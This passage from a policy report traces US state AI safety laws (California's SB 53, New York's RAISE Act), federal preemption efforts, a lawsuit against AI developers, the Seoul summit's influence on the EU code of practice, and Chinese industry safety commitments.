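Campaign groups are testing the unfair competition law more broadly. Four organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies are building systems they can't reliably control and "must be stopped". The complaint asks a court for something closer to the halt that legislators in both states failed to enact, which goes far beyond enforcing a company's own commitments.

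### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress passed the bill without the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law.

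The latest proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has sponsors in both parties, who have released it for discussion but not formally introduced it. It would set up a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with an Illinois law, SB 315, which is expected to start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). American developers would still have to satisfy the EU, so they would probably keep their frameworks.

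### How much of this came from Seoul?

The duties in the AI Act did not come from the summit. EU negotiators settled the main points in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024. The member states gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their pledges.

Summit commitments more likely entered law through the code of practice. Drafting began a few months after the Seoul summit, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes. Participants could comment on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before the companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit. Some companies were therefore writing their frameworks while experts in Brussels were deciding what such frameworks should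 contain.

Velasco and colleagues wrote that the code built on earlier summit commitments, and interface, a European think tank, cites the Seoul text in its paper on the code. Both are outside accounts, and the chairs themselves explain their chapter as a way to comply with the Act. The chapter's recitals set out general principles, such as managing risk throughout a model's life, without tracing their origins. Some influence from Seoul is plausible on this evidence, but a dated drafting note that borrowed from the pledges would be much better evidence.

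Available documents trace California's SB 53 mainly to a group of experts convened by Newsom. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, issued in July 2025 by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, credits the group's recommendations for the new provisions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also trace the law's approach to the group's report, and say that SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Wiener had also introduced SB 1047, a bill to require safety protocols and limit releases, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit.

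The main rival explanation is that legislators copied the companies. Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul pledges also drew inspiration from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. A common source would make the pledges and the laws look alike even if no legislator had read the Seoul text. SB 53's findings fit this explanation, because they describe frameworks as a practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but not consistently enough.

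Comparing individual elements doesn't show whether the laws drew on the summit commitments or on company policies. Thresholds, testing and conditions for halting were all in company policies before the summit, so lawmakers could have taken them from either source. The Seoul commitments don't mention incident reporting, and the AI Act required it before they were made. The legislators who added it in California and New York must have taken it from another source.

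Seoul's influence was probably indirect. By the time California's legislature passed SB 53, most of the original signatories had a framework, and several had published theirs just before the summit deadline. Legislators can more easily require a practice that most of the affected companies already follow, and those companies can less easily argue that it is impossible. The summit may have helped turn a practice of a few companies into one that legislators could call normal. Interviews with the drafters in Brussels and Sacramento could test this.

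The safety report that began at Bletchley Park is more visibly connected to how officials apply the laws. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, also helped write Singer and colleagues' guide to applying SB 53. Like the report, the guide uses the idea of an "evidence dilemma" to explain why California should collect more information before it writes stricter rules. Another of the guide's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates.

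### China's parallel commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They included Zhipu AI, which had also signed at Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not. The companies promised measures such as dedicated safety teams, adversarial testing, data security and greater transparency. These overlap with the good practices listed at Seoul, but the companies did not promise to set risk thresholds or to halt if they couldn't meet them.

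Some of these commitments have a counterpart in Chinese law that predates them. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials use the rule largely to control illegal and politically sensitive content. It does not require developers to publish a framework for severe risks, so it could not make up for the Chinese signatories' failure to publish one after the Seoul summit.
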